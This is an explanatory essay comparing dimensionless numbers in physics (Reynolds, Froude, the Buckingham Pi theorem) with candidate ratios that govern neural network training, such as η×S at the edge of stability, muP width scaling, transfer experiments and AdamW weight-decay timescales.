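# Candidate dimensionless quantities governing neural network training

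## Dimensionless numbers in physics and units in neural network training

A dimensionless quantity is a number whose value does not depend on the units of measurement. The ratio of a ship's length to its width is a simple example, and the Reynolds number of the flow in a pipe is a less obvious one. The Reynolds number combines the fluid's speed, density and viscosity with the pipe's diameter. Engineers use such numbers to apply results from small experiments to large machines. When the relevant dimensionless quantities have equal values in a scale model and the full-size system, measurements on the model, suitably rescaled, also hold for the full-size system. Gan and Xie (2025), in *A Tutorial on Dimensionless Learning*, report more than 1,200 known dimensionless numbers, in fields from heat transfer to finance.

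Training neural networks poses a similar problem of scale. A company trains its largest language model once, at great expense, and must fix many settings before it starts. It can afford to try many combinations only on small models. Researchers have therefore looked for ratios to hold fixed as networks grow. The main candidates are the learning rate relative to the network's width and to the curvature of its loss, depth relative to width, training tokens per parameter, batch size relative to gradient noise, and the timescale that weight decay sets. Researchers don't yet know whether matching any of these makes small and large networks train alike, as matching the Reynolds number makes flow alike in small and large pipes.

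### Pipe flow and the Buckingham Pi theorem

When fluid moves steadily through a long, straight, smooth pipe, the pressure drop per metre, G, determines how strong a pump the pipe needs. G depends on the fluid's average speed v, density ρ and viscosity μ (its resistance to shearing), and on the pipe's diameter d. Testing every combination of ten values of each of these four variables would take 10,000 experiments.

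The Buckingham Pi theorem reduces the work to about ten. Take any equation among physical variables that holds in every system of units. By the theorem, one can rewrite it as an equation among dimensionless groups, and the number of groups equals the number of variables minus the number of independent dimensions. The pipe has five variables (G, v, d, ρ, μ) and three dimensions (mass, length, time), which leaves two groups. A common choice is

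Re = ρvd/μ and C = Gd/(ρv²),

where Re is the Reynolds number and C is a friction coefficient. Whatever the law of pipe friction is, it must have the form C = f(Re), and ten experiments at ten values of Re trace out f. The theorem carries the name of Edgar Buckingham, who published it in 1914, though course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list earlier versions by A. Vaschy (1892) and D. Riabouchinsky (1911).

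The derivation is short, and *Data-driven discovery of self-similarity using neural networks* (Watanabe, Ishii and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of it. Three variables with independent dimensions, say ρ, v and d, can be multiplied together in powers that cancel the units of the other two. This leaves an equation among ρ, v, d, Re and C. Changing the units of mass, length and time can give ρ, v and d any positive numerical values, but it leaves Re and C unchanged. Since the equation must hold in any units, ρ, v and d can enter it only through Re and C.

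A thin water tube and an oil pipeline show what this buys.

| | Water tube | Oil pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter d | 0.02 m | 1 m |
| Speed v | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Density ρ | 1,000 kg/m³ | 900 kg/m³ |
| Viscosity μ | 0.001 Pa·s | 0.045 Pa·s |
| Reynolds number ρvd/μ | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Pressure drop per metre G | about 2,200 Pa (measured) | about 40 Pa (predicted) |

The tube's measured pressure drop gives C = 2,200 × 0.02 / (1,000 × 2²) = 0.011. The pipeline has the same Re, so it must have the same C, which gives G = 0.011 × 900 × 2² / 1, or about 40 pascals per metre. The two flows are also either both smooth (laminar) or both turbulent, because the transition between the two depends on the Reynolds number, as Osborne Reynolds found in a study of pipes in 1883.

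The theorem fixes the number of groups but not which ones to use. The product Re × C, which equals Gd²/(μv), is also dimensionless and could replace C. It is the better choice for slow, laminar flow, because it then equals 32 at every Reynolds number and the density drops out of the problem. If the dimensions of the variables are listed in a matrix, the groups correspond to vectors in its null space (the vectors that the matrix sends to zero). Any basis of that space gives a valid set of groups, as Gan and Xie explain, and any group can be replaced by a nonzero power of itself.

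The theorem also does not rank the groups by importance, which Cheng, Zhang and He (2026) try to do with data in *AI Buckingham*. One of their cases is an electrically conducting fluid in a square duct under a magnetic field. The problem has six variables and four dimensions, which leaves two groups. In 483 simulated flows, however, a single fitted group predicted the mean velocity about as well as two did, and the exponents of the magnetic field and the fluid's resistivity in that group had magnitudes of only 0.005 and 0.003. Magnetism therefore hardly affected the mean velocity over the simulated range, which dimensional analysis alone could not have shown.

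### Ship models and partial similarity

Pipes are an easy case because one number governs the flow. A ship is harder because it also makes waves, which depend on gravity through the Froude number, v/√(gl), where v is the ship's speed, g the acceleration of gravity and l the length of the hull. The friction of water along the hull depends on the Reynolds number. A scale model in a towing tank cannot match both of the full-size ship's numbers.

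A ship 100 metres long travelling at 10 metres per second has a Froude number of about 0.32. A 1:25 scale model, 4 metres long, has the same Froude number at 2 metres per second, because speed must scale with the square root of length. At those speeds the ship's Reynolds number is about a billion and the model's is about 8 million, 125 times smaller. To match the ship's Reynolds number in water, the model would have to move at 250 metres per second. Matching both numbers at once would require a liquid with 1/125 of water's kinematic viscosity (viscosity divided by density), and no such liquid exists.

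William Froude's solution, in the nineteenth century, was to match the number that mattered most for the hard part of the problem. Engineers tow the model at the ship's Froude number, subtract an estimate of the model's friction from its total drag, scale up the remainder, which is mostly wave-making drag, and add an estimate of the full-size hull's friction. The model and ship make similar waves, but their friction is not similar. Systems are similar only in particular respects, so a useful claim of similarity specifies which ones.

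Similarity also requires the same shape. According to Physics Today's *Dynamic similarity the dimensionless science*, a model and its prototype are geometrically similar only if all their corresponding lengths, including surface roughness, are in proportion. The ratio of width to depth is a rough counterpart of shape in a network, and increasing only the width changes that ratio.

### How a neural network learns

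A neural network is a function with N adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, where N is very large. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each possible next token. The loss is a single number that measures how poor the predictions are. Language models generally use cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual next token. Training lowers the loss by making small changes to the weights.

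At each step the training program takes a batch of B tokens and computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, that is, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, then moves each weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient.

The factor η (eta) is the learning rate. The procedure is stochastic because each batch is a random sample, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. After T steps the network has processed D = B × T tokens.

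The network consists of layers, each of which transforms a vector of numbers and passes the result on. The length of that vector is the width n, and the number of layers is the depth L. Most weights are in matrices whose row and column counts are proportional to n, so N grows roughly as L × n².

Large language models have mostly used another optimizer, Adam, in place of SGD. For each weight Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average s of their squares, and it changes the weight by

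−η × m/(√s + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients are always large therefore moves no faster than one whose gradients are always small. Many recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step. The variant AdamW does this separately from the gradient step, by subtracting η × λ × weight, where λ (lambda) is the weight-decay coefficient.

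Practitioners call settings such as η, λ, B, T, n and L hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the parameters that training adjusts. According to *Want to understand hyperparameter selection (and why should theorists care)?*, an online chapter for theorists, it is not uncommon for the search for good values to take 10 to 100 times the effort and compute of the final training run. The chapter compares tuning a small network and carrying the values over to a large one to civil engineers' use of scaled-down models. When the networks differ in width, the rules that make this possible are called maximal update parameterization, or muP.

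*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares hyperparameters to the constants of a physical system, with the Reynolds number as an example. Calculating the detailed motion of a turbulent fluid is extremely hard, but one line of arithmetic is enough to predict whether the flow will be turbulent and what a wider pipe or a faster flow would do. Simon, Kunin and colleagues want the same kind of coarse forecast for training, whose full dynamics are also very hard to solve.

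Simon and colleagues do not propose a single number that plays the role of the Reynolds number in training. They discuss two partial cases of the analogy, which are how learning rate and batch size trade off and how the learning rate should change with width. They do note that training has an advantage over most natural systems, because the experimenter wrote its equation of motion, the update rule, and can measure every weight, gradient and loss value along the way.

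### The units of learning rate, curvature and weight decay

One can read the units of the quantities in an explicit update rule directly from the rule. *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2019) does this for SGD. If the weights have the unit [weight] and the loss has the unit [loss], then the gradient has the unit [loss]/[weight], because it is a change in loss per change in weight. The step η × gradient is a change in weight, so the learning rate η must have the unit [weight]²/[loss].

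Although weights are just numbers in a computer, they can be given a unit, which stands for a choice of scale that the programmer could have made differently. Suppose the program stores every weight at a tenth of its value and multiplies by ten whenever it uses one. The network still computes the same function, but its gradients with respect to the stored numbers are ten times larger, while the changes those numbers need are ten times smaller. The SGD learning rate therefore has to fall by a factor of 100 to produce the same training run, which is why its unit contains [weight]². *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) builds a system on this idea and treats a unit as a rule for how a quantity inside the network changes when someone rescales the computation.

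Multiplying the loss by ten shows how SGD and Adam differ. Suppose the gradient for some weight is 0.4 and the SGD learning rate is 0.05, so the weight moves by 0.02. After the change, the gradient is 4 and the weight would move by 0.2, so the learning rate has to drop to 0.005 to keep the step at 0.02. With Adam, if the gradient has been a steady 0.4 for a while, then m = 0.4 and √s = 0.4, their ratio is 1, and the weight moves by η. After the change, m and √s are both 4, so the weight still moves by η. Adam's learning rate therefore has the unit [weight] alone.

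Adam's ε is a small exception. Kim and colleagues note that Adam's ratio is dimensionless only if ε has the unit of a gradient. In practice ε is a fixed number such as 0.00000001, so the scale of the loss does matter where gradients are small enough to be comparable with ε.

Kim and colleagues treat cross-entropy, and therefore a language model's loss, as dimensionless because it is the logarithm of a probability. Squared error has the square of the predicted quantity's unit. It is safer here to keep the unit [loss] even for cross-entropy, since people do rescale it. Cross-entropy is 1.44 times larger in bits (base-2 logarithms) than in nats (natural logarithms), and summing the loss over a batch instead of averaging it multiplies the loss by the batch size. Either change alters the right learning rate for SGD.

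| Quantity | Unit |
|---|---|
| Gradient | [loss]/[weight] |
| Curvature of the loss, including sharpness | [loss]/[weight]² |
| Learning rate η, SGD | [weight]²/[loss] |
| Learning rate η, Adam and AdamW | [weight] |
| Weight-decay coefficient λ, AdamW | 1/[weight] |
| η × λ, AdamW | pure number per step |
| N, D, B, T, n, L | counts |

Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Sharpness, S, is the largest curvature in any direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). Its unit is the inverse of the unit of the SGD learning rate η, so η × S is a pure number. The Pi theorem gives the same result more systematically. The four quantities η, S, a typical weight size σ and a typical value of the loss involve two units, so they form two independent dimensionless groups, for instance η × S and η × loss/σ².

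In many networks, each layer in effect has its own weight unit, a complication that pipe flow doesn't have. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged. This rescaling changes the sharpness S but not the function, so the product η × S is dimensionless only if all layers share the same weight unit.

The typical size of a weight also has to be defined. Park and colleagues use the spread of the random initial weights. In the usual initialization scheme, this spread shrinks as one over the square root of the width, so the width, which is a count, enters a quantity that has units. They divide the amount of noise in SGD by the square of this spread. The resulting "normalized" noise scale, which they study in their experiments, still has the unit 1/[loss]. It can be used to compare networks of different width but not different losses.

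Weight decay is simpler. AdamW subtracts η × λ × weight at each step, so η × λ is the fraction of a weight removed per step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that fraction is 1/10,000, and a weight that received no gradient would decay to about 37% of its value in 10,000 steps. Dividing this decay time by the length of the run gives a dimensionless number, which is 0.2 for a run of 50,000 steps. Researchers call this ratio the AdamW timescale. It equals 1/(η × λ × T), or B/(η × λ × D), where T is the number of steps, B is the batch size and D is the amount of training data.

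### What unit analysis leaves open

The last row of the table above is a problem for dimensional analysis. Parameters (N), tokens (D), steps (T), layers (L) and vector entries (n) are counts, so they are already dimensionless and the Pi theorem cannot reduce their number. It also gives no reason to prefer D/N to D/N², D/√N or D itself, since all four are dimensionless.

The amount of data needed to scale up a model depends heavily on which ratio of tokens D to parameters N is held fixed. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters trains well on 2 billion tokens. A similar model with 10 billion parameters would need 200 billion tokens if D/N is held fixed, 20 billion if D/√N is, and 20 trillion if D/N² is. Dimensional analysis cannot determine which ratio is right, because all three are dimensionless. The same is true of depth L and width n, for which L/n, L/n² and L²/n are all admissible.

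Grigory Barenblatt distinguished two kinds of similarity by what happens when a dimensionless group becomes extremely large or small, a criterion that Watanabe and colleagues restate. Suppose an outcome depends on two groups a and b, and a goes to infinity or to zero. If the outcome settles to a finite limit that depends on b alone, the similarity is of the first kind, or complete. If it does not, but would settle as a function of a combination such as b/a^p for some particular exponent p, the similarity is of the second kind, or incomplete. (Engineers sometimes also use "incomplete similarity" for the ship model's problem, which is a different matter.) Dimensional analysis cannot determine p, because b/a^p is dimensionless for any p.

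Training a single weight w with loss ½Sw² gives an example of the first kind. The gradient is Sw, so each SGD step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηS, and T steps multiply it by (1 − ηS)^T. This factor is 0.349 for ten steps with ηS = 0.1, 0.358 for twenty steps with ηS = 0.05, and 0.366 for a hundred steps with ηS = 0.01, approaching a limit of 0.368. As ηS becomes small, only the product ηS × T matters. Theorists use the same fact for whole networks. The online chapter on hyperparameters recommends that they treat η × T as an effective training time wherever the learning rate is small enough, instead of considering η and T separately.

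Cheng and colleagues mention a scaling by the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld, for flow through a pipe with a rough wall, as an example of similarity of the second kind. The height r of the bumps on the wall adds a group, r/d, so the friction coefficient C now depends on both Re and r/d. Measurements fall close to one curve if one plots C × Re^(1/4) against (r/d) × Re^(3/4). These exponents come from the physics of turbulence, since a check of units would allow any others.

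Ratios of counts in training have to come from either a theoretical limit or an experiment. Simon and colleagues describe how theorists let two counts go to infinity together and sometimes find that the result depends on the ratio at which they grow. The standard illustration is a large matrix of independent random numbers with equal variance, which stretches some vectors more than others. The smallest stretch factor is about 0.17 of the largest for a matrix of 1,000 rows and 500 columns, about 0.17 again for 10,000 rows and 5,000 columns, and about 0.63 for 10,000 rows and 500 columns. A calculation proves that rows divided by columns is the right dimensionless group here. Simon and colleagues list several ratios that have turned up this way in theories of learning, including data to parameters, width to depth in some simple architectures, and learning rate to batch size.

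For realistic language models, such calculations mostly do not exist, and there is reason to expect awkward exponents. The loss of large models falls as a power of model size, of data and of compute. Simon and colleagues observe that the exponents of these power laws do not look like the simple fractions that elementary dimensional arguments produce. No theory yet predicts them reliably from first principles. So when a candidate is a plain ratio such as tokens per parameter, the exponent of one is an empirical claim, and an experiment could show that 0.9 or 1.1 fits better.

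### Three tests for a candidate

The pipe suggests what to ask of each candidate, and the Reynolds number itself meets all three requirements.

A candidate quantity should be free of arbitrary units. The SGD learning rate alone is not, as the example of multiplying the loss by ten showed. Counts are, except that the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer. Two teams with different tokenizers can train models of the same size on the same text and report different numbers of tokens per parameter. A ratio of tokens to tokens, such as batch size divided by a noise scale counted in tokens, avoids this problem.

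Experimenters can set some dimensionless quantities before training, such as tokens per parameter and the ratio of width to depth. These are control variables, like the Reynolds number of a planned pipeline, which an engineer can calculate in advance. Sharpness and gradient noise are measured variables, which change as the network learns and have to be read off during the run. A measured variable can still explain a great deal, but it is harder to use for planning. Two networks may also show the same value because training drives every network to it, in which case the match is no evidence that they are alike in anything else.

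When a dimensionless quantity is held fixed, different rescaled outcomes agree across sizes in different systems. In pipes, the friction coefficient agrees. In ship models at equal Froude number, the waves agree but the friction does not. In networks, the outcome that agrees might be the best learning rate, the shape of the loss curve, the final loss or what the trained model can do, and agreement in one does not guarantee agreement in another. The rescaling deserves as much scrutiny as the agreement. An engineer computes C from speed, density and diameter, all known beforehand, and so can predict the pressure drop in a pipe that nobody has built. If a comparison of networks divides each loss curve by that run's own final loss, the curves may well coincide, but the large model's final loss must be predicted separately.

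## Learning rate relative to network width and loss curvature

Whether a learning rate η is large or small depends on the network, and researchers have compared it with the network's width n and with the curvature of the loss. The comparison with curvature uses the product η × S, where S is the sharpness. This product has a stability threshold that can be derived exactly, which makes it the closest of the candidates to the Reynolds number in form.

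### The stability threshold for gradient descent

In the earlier example of a single weight w with loss ½Sw², each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηS. The minimum is at w = 0, so training converges only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires ηS to be between 0 and 2.

| ηS | Factor per step | w after 10 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
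| 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.107 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | 6.19 |

When the product of the learning rate and the curvature is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots the minimum at every step but lands closer to it each time. Above 2, it lands farther away each time, and the oscillation grows exponentially.

With many weights, a quadratic loss splits into separate one-weight problems, one along each eigenvector of the Hessian. As the learning rate η increases, the direction with the highest curvature becomes unstable first, so the sharpness S, which is the curvature in that direction, matters more than the average curvature. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, ηS is 1.8 and the weights converge along both directions. At η = 0.11, ηS is 2.2 and the weights diverge along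 the high-curvature direction while still converging along the other.

The threshold of 2 applies to plain gradient descent. Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, and in its most common version this raises the threshold to 2 + 2β, or 3.8 for β = 0.9.

### The edge of stability

A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so its curvature changes as the weights move. Textbook analyses of gradient descent assume that ηS stays below 2 for the whole run. Cohen and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring the sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient on all the training examples and so has no sampling noise.

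One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. With η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed until it reached 200, where ηS = 2. The weights then oscillated along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as expected from the table above. The loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or slightly above 200 for the rest of the run, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer stretches.

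The sharpness also levelled off near 2/η at other learning rates. The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks, in a small transformer trained on text, and in runs with momentum, where the sharpness levelled off at the momentum threshold. Cohen and colleagues call the initial climb progressive sharpening and the plateau the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate mid-run from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness was no longer limited by the larger learning rate and immediately began to climb again, stopping only when it reached the new threshold.

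A very small η avoids the edge of stability but requires many more training steps. In a VGG network (a standard image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10 with almost infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold would therefore require η < 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps. That run began with ηS at about 1, and its threshold sharpness was 2/0.16 = 12.5.

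Why doesn't training diverge? Suppose the weights oscillate around an average point w̄, and let x be their current displacement along the steepest direction u. A Taylor expansion of the gradient gives

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄).

The term xSu drives the oscillation, but it averages to zero because x keeps changing sign. The last term does not average to zero, because x² is always positive. This term is proportional to the gradient of the sharpness S, so a step against it moves the weights toward flatter regions. Large oscillations therefore lower S until ηS falls below 2. The oscillations then die down, and S can climb again.

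Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged over the oscillations to get a smooth equation for the path of w̄:

dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the mean squared size of the oscillation. This is the form for a single unstable direction, and they also derived a general one for several. They found σ² by requiring that the sharpness stay exactly at 2/η, since only one value of σ² makes the push toward flatness cancel progressive sharpening. In their experiments this value matched the measured size of the oscillations. The path that the equation predicted also stayed close to the real weights over long runs, whereas ordinary gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) drifted away once the sharpness reached the threshold.

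The derivation is informal, covers only full-batch training, and assumes that progressive sharpening occurs. Simon and colleagues list a quantitative explanation of progressive sharpening in realistic networks as an open problem.

### Training itself sets the value of η × S

The same feedback makes η × S a poor control variable. An experimenter chooses η, and training then changes S until the product is about 2, so two networks that share this value may have little else in common.

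An experimenter can measure the initial sharpness S₀ before the first step and use the starting value η × S₀ for planning, but this value does not determine the best learning rate. An old rule of thumb is to set η = 1/S, measuring S again at every step. In the 2021 experiments, a constant learning rate of 1/S₀ clearly outperformed this rule, even though the loss often rose from one step to the next. The threshold separates stable from unstable steps on a quadratic, but the fastest training of a real network crosses it repeatedly.

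Cohen and colleagues found that with SGD, which uses random batches, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, and no formula predicted from the run's settings where it would settle. Larger learning rates and smaller batches both lead to lower sharpness, so some form of the feedback seems to remain. Large language models train on random batches, so the exact threshold does not apply to them.

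### Why the learning rate must change with width

Width, unlike sharpness, is known before training starts. To see how it should affect the learning rate, consider one unit in a hidden layer. Its output y is a weighted sum of the n outputs of the layer before it:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose each xᵢ has a size of about 1. The usual initialization draws the weights at random with a typical size of 1/√n. The n terms then have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is only about √n times as large as a single term, and y is about 1 at any width.

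Training updates do not cancel in this way. The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is δ × xᵢ, where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to y and is the same for all n weights. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so it moves each weight by about η, in the direction opposite to the sign of δ × xᵢ. The resulting change in y is

Δy = Δw₁x₁ + … + Δwₙxₙ ≈ −η × sign(δ) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

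Every term in this sum has the same sign, so the output changes by about η × n, while its initial size does not depend on n. With η = 0.01, one step changes y by about 2.56 in a network of width 256 and by about 41 in a network of width 4,096. To keep the change the same, η must be proportional to 1/n, so the wider network needs a learning rate of 0.01 × 256/4,096 = 0.000625.

This makes η × n, which is 2.56 in both networks, the candidate control variable for Adam. Adam's learning rate has the unit [weight], so η × n is a pure number only because x and y both have a size of about 1, which fixes the unit of the weights between them.

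The calculation considers a single training example. In a batch, the gradients from different examples point in partly different directions, so the update aligns less well with any one input. The 1/n rule requires only that the degree of alignment not depend on the width, an assumption that can fail in real training runs.

Plain SGD needs no 1/n factor in the learning rate for hidden layers of width n, provided the output weights are small enough. Each hidden unit then contributes only about 1/n of the network's output, so the backpropagated gradient δ shrinks as 1/n, and the SGD step shrinks with it. Adam removes this scaling when it normalizes the gradient, so the user has to restore it through the learning rate.

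### The muP rules for input, hidden and output layers

Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced muP (maximal update parameterization) in 2021. They wrote each setting as a constant times a power of the width n, such as η = η₀ × n^c for the learning rate, and asked which exponents lead to sensible training as n goes to infinity. As Simon and colleagues summarize the answer, all scalings under which training neither explodes nor leaves the network unchanged fall into two classes. In the neural tangent parameterization, the hidden layers' representations of the input stay at their random initial values, while in muP they keep changing during training at any width.

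*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the rules for AdamW. Here m is the factor by which the width grows, and the last two columns apply the rules to the example above, where m = 16.

| Layer | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate | Learning rate at width 256 | Learning rate at width 4,096 |
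|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | unchanged | unchanged | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hidden | × 1/m | × 1/m | 0.01 | 0.000625 |
| Output | × 1/m² | × 1/m | 0.01 | 0.000625 |

The input layer of a language model looks up a stored vector for each token rather than summing over n terms, so nothing in it grows with the width and its learning rate stays at 0.01.

The output layer sums over n hidden units and needs smaller initial weights than a hidden layer, again because of alignment. Training moves each hidden unit in a direction that depends on the sign of its output weight, so the units' effects on the output add up. If the output weights had a typical size of 1/√n, a change of about 1 in every hidden unit would change the network's output by about √n. Weights of size 1/n, whose variance is 1/n², keep that change at about 1. They also make a very wide network's output close to zero before training, but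 it grows to a normal size as the network learns.

### Experiments on transfer across width

If muP works, the best value of η₀ should be the same at every width, so a team could use less compute by finding it on a narrow model. In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this on transformers of different widths trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. According to Simon and colleagues, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard parameterization but hardly changed under muP. The 2022 work also extended the method to models on the scale of GPT-3.

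Developers adopted muP quickly. Several published recipes for large language models use variants of it, and *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) points to signs of it in commercial models too, including in the configuration files of Grok-2. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) cites several later tests with mixed results for language and image-generating models.

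### Why transfer works at finite width

An argument about infinite width does not prove that the best learning rate converges as width grows. Even if the rate does converge, it might do so only in networks wider than anyone trains.

Hayou closed the first gap for linear networks, a simple case in which layers only multiply by matrices. Full-batch gradient descent trains the hidden layers on squared error while the first and last layers stay fixed. After one step, the output is a polynomial in η whose degree is the number L of trained layers. Under muP, the coefficients of η² and all higher powers vanish as the width n grows, so the output becomes linear in η and the loss becomes a parabola, whose minimum is easy to find. For a single training example with inputs of typical size 1, the minimum is at η = 1/L. At finite width, the best learning rate differs from its infinite-width value by an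 amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

After two or more steps, the higher powers no longer vanish. Hayou proved that the best learning rate still converges to a nonzero constant if the limiting loss has a single lowest point. Networks with nonlinear units trained with Adam showed the same stability in experiments, but the proof does not cover them. Under the standard parameterization, the best learning rate for the first step goes to zero.

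The second gap concerns speed. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, point out that convergence alone does not make it worthwhile to tune a small model. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so an error in the learning rate raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error. They call transfer fast if this increase shrinks faster with width than the difference between the loss and its infinite-width value. They proved that, for large compute budgets, tuning a small model and copying the settings beats tuning the large model directly exactly when transfer is fast.

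Fast transfer occurred in a four-layer language model trained with Adam on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A learning rate tuned at width 128 was almost optimal at every width up to 2,048, even though the loss was still improving with width. The loss's distance from its infinite-width limit shrank only as n^−0.52, where n is the width.

Their formula can be applied to a team that must tune four settings, where the loss converges as n^−0.52, the best settings converge as 1/n, and the compute needed for a run grows as n². A thousandfold increase in total compute then divides the remaining loss gap by about 3.3 with direct tuning and by about 6 with transfer.

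muP does not guarantee this advantage. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a two-layer network, under muP, to classify random points in 64 dimensions by whether they lay inside or outside a sphere. This function needs a very wide two-layer network to approximate it. The best learning rate kept drifting as the width grew, so slowly that transfer had no estimated advantage over direct tuning. In another artificial task, the learning rate that was best up to a width of 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks. Fast transfer therefore depends on the task as well as on the scaling rules.

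### Sharpness and other quantities that stay equal across widths

If the best learning rate stays the same as networks get wider while the loss keeps improving, some quantity that governs the learning rate must stop changing at a smaller width than the loss does. Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) propose in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* that this quantity is the sharpness. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at several widths. Under muP, the sharpness curves nearly coincided for the whole run, rising and then levelling off close to the edge of stability, while the loss curves separated because wider networks learned faster. Under the neural tangent parameterization, wider networks had lower sharpness, and the best learning rate changed with width.

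Noci and colleagues multiply the raw sharpness S by the factor by which their version of muP scales the learning rate. The product η × S, rather than S alone, therefore agrees across widths at a given η₀. This links the two candidates, because when the learning rate follows the muP width rule, η × S follows nearly the same course in networks of different width.

Agreement on the plateau is weak evidence, because the feedback described above would bring any two networks to ηS = 2. Agreement during the climb is stronger evidence, since nothing forces the sharpness of a narrow and a wide network to rise at the same rate. Noci and colleagues partly explain this agreement for a two-layer linear network. Under muP, a few summary quantities of that network follow equations that do not contain the width, and only their starting values differ, by about 1/√n.

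The exceptions also suggest a link between sharpness and the best learning rate. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness drops late in training. This drop came at different times in networks of different width, and the best learning rate also shifted slightly. This evidence is still only correlational. The threshold determines which learning rates are stable for a given curvature, but nobody has derived the best learning rate from it.

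Ghosh and colleagues looked for a more direct explanation. At each step, they split the decrease in loss due to each weight matrix into contributions from separate directions and ranked these by size. They first smoothed out the oscillations so that the contributions added up to almost exactly the real decrease. In the language model trained with Adam, the top 60 directions accounted for most of the learning, and their total contribution was nearly the same at every width. The other directions contributed more in wider networks, but this extra contribution changed little with the learning rate near its best value. On this account, the best learning rate depends mainly on the top directions.

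Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with Muon, a recent alternative to Adam that makes the update roughly equally large in all directions. With Muon, only about the top 10 directions agreed across widths. The learning rate also transferred less well. At large widths, the rate tuned at width 128 gave a noticeably higher loss than the best rate. Seeing both effects together supports the explanation, though in a second experiment with Muon the best learning rate moved and the loss was hardly any worse. Ghosh and colleagues describe their evidence as qualitative, because measuring convergence rates in realistic models would take too many runs.

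### What muP leaves to be tuned, and what still differs

muP supplies the exponents and leaves the constants open. In the example above, only a search on the small model can show that 0.01 was a good choice to begin with. The friction curve of a pipe also has to come from experiment, but engineers measured it once for all fluids. A new architecture or data set may need a new search for η₀.

There may also be many constants to find. Mlodozeniec and colleagues gave each of 13 kinds of component in a transformer its own learning rate, weight decay and other settings, which they tuned on a model with 50 million parameters. A model with one shared value for each setting needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. The separately tuned settings carried over to a run with about 600 times as much compute and still made training 1.32 times faster. Transferring them required rules for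 depth, batch size and run length as well as width.

Two networks with the same best learning rate also need not learn the same function. Wider networks reach a lower loss, so their predictions must differ from those of narrower networks on some inputs. Ghosh and colleagues studied these differences in two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 by measuring how much learning each image depended on the lower-ranked directions. Images that depended little on these directions were visually simple, such as plain pictures of aeroplanes. The images that were easy in this sense were largely the same across network widths, while the hard ones varied more.

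The best learning rate was the same at all widths for the easiest quarter of the images, but for the hardest 5% it fell as width increased, so a value copied from a small network was too high for a large one. Average loss hides this difference because easy examples dominate the average. A developer who cares mainly about rare, difficult cases could therefore choose the wrong learning rate by following a transfer rule that works well for average loss.

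### Weight decay and the alignment assumption

Kosson and colleagues dispute whether muP's reasoning describes most of a real training run. They consider how much a weight update changes a layer's output, relative to the output's current size:

relative change in output = A × relative change in weights.

The alignment ratio A measures how well the update lines up with the layer's inputs relative to how well the existing weights do. At initialization the weights are random and the update is not, so A grows as √n. In a network 16 times wider, A is four times larger. muP's learning rate is 16 times smaller there and the initial weights are four times smaller. The relative change in weights is therefore four times smaller, which cancels the increase in A, as it should.

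Kosson and colleagues then measured A while training Llama-style language models. It fell quickly from its initial value to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. They attribute this to batches that are large compared with the width, which is normal in practice but never occurs in the infinite-width limit from which muP is derived. Once A no longer depends on width, the relative change in weights should not depend on width either. muP's smaller learning rate would then make wide networks learn too slowly.

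Whether this happens depends on how the weight decay λ changes when muP lowers the learning rate η. In AdamW, updates make the weights grow and decay makes them shrink, and the two balance when the typical weight is proportional to √(η/λ). After that, the relative change in weights per step is proportional to √(η × λ). The table uses a starting value of λ = 0.1.

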